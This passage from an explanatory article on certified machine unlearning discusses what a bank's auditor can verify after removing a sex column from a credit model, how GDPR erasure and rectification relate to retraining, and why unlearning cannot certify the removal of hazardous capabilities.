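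The update approximates a model retrained without the proxies, which is meant to bring predictions closer to independence by treating the groups more equally. The certificate covers only how closely the update matches retraining, not whether the retrained model treats the groups more equally.

### What an auditor can conclude from a certificate

Suppose a bank has revoked the sex column from a logistic regression and presents a certificate with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.0001. The theorem of Guo and colleagues rests on conditions that the auditor would have to check:

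- **Noise.** The bank must have drawn the noise vector before training, from the stated distribution. Looking at the vector is not enough, because a bank could draw a hundred vectors and keep the one that gives the most accurate model. The auditor needs a record of the draw, such as a random seed fixed in advance.
- **Regularisation.** The penalty must cover every weight with the strength used in the bound. Statistical software often leaves the intercept out, and strong convexity with the stated constant then no longer follows from the penalty.
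- **Exact minimum.** At the original parameters, the gradient of the training loss should be zero with the noise term included. Guo and colleagues note that their result can accommodate an approximate minimum at the price of a small additional error.
- **Residual.** The gradient residual on the corrected data must stay below the limit used to set the noise. That limit must not depend on the noise vector. After several corrections, the limit applies to the sum of their residuals.

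These checks require the parameters, the noise vector and both versions of the data. Xu and Strohmer object that outsiders who see only a released model cannot verify a guarantee defined by comparison with a retrained one. Their argument concerns deleted rows, but it applies equally to columns. The objection is weaker for an auditor with full access to a convex model, who can compute the residual directly.

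If every check succeeds, the auditor can conclude that the updated model is about as likely as a retrained one to have any given property, including an undesirable one. Suppose 99% of models retrained without the sex column would show a gap of more than 10 points between men's and women's approval rates. The certificate then limits the updated model's chance of avoiding such a gap to e^0.1 × 1% + 0.01%, or about 1.1%, so the discrimination almost certainly remains.

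To assess causal influence or independence, the auditor has to test the updated model itself. Independence tests require each person's sex alongside the model's predictions. CAFÉ also requires data on sex, to estimate how the other columns depend on it, as well as a causal ordering. If the bank deletes the column from all its records, nobody can run either test on the bank's data.

### Erasure and rectification

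The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people rights to rectification (Article 16) and erasure (Article 17). Rectification requires a company to replace inaccurate personal data with the correct value, which resembles changing a feature value or a label while keeping the person's row in the table. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, mention a similar duty in Virginia's privacy law and suggest that a company could meet it by retraining on the corrected data. An update that matches the retrained model would serve the same purpose. Overwriting a credit card number with random digits can serve erasure but not rectification.

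The bank removes the sex column from every row because it should not use sex in its decisions. That reason concerns the model's behaviour more than the stored data. The recorded values are usually accurate, and no applicant needs to have asked for the change.

Warnecke and colleagues read the GDPR as giving people a right to have their data removed from trained models too, but Bogen and colleagues consider this an open legal question. They also point out that retraining without a person's data does not control what a generative model produces. The model can still generate a deleted telephone number from what it learned about other numbers, or infer someone's health from the records of similar people and a few details in a prompt. Removing the data may be enough if the complaint is that a company used it without consent, but the company also has to restrict the model's outputs if the complaint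 is about what the model reveals.

### Hazardous capabilities

Some researchers and policymakers also propose using unlearning to remove dangerous capabilities from AI models, such as helping someone make a chemical weapon. The certificate cannot cover this because it requires a list of changed points and their corrected versions, and a capability is not a column or a set of labels. Bogen and colleagues note that someone could derive formulas for toxic molecules from a high-school chemistry course. Deleting only explicit recipes would therefore leave the means to reconstruct them, and deleting all of that chemistry would also remove a great deal of harmless knowledge. Without an agreed corrected dataset, there is no retrained model to match, and the gradient residual cannot be measured.

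Even when developers choose something to remove, users can supply the missing information in a prompt. Bogen and colleagues also cite research in which further training on unrelated, harmless material restored a model's ability to answer questions about biological hazards after unlearning.
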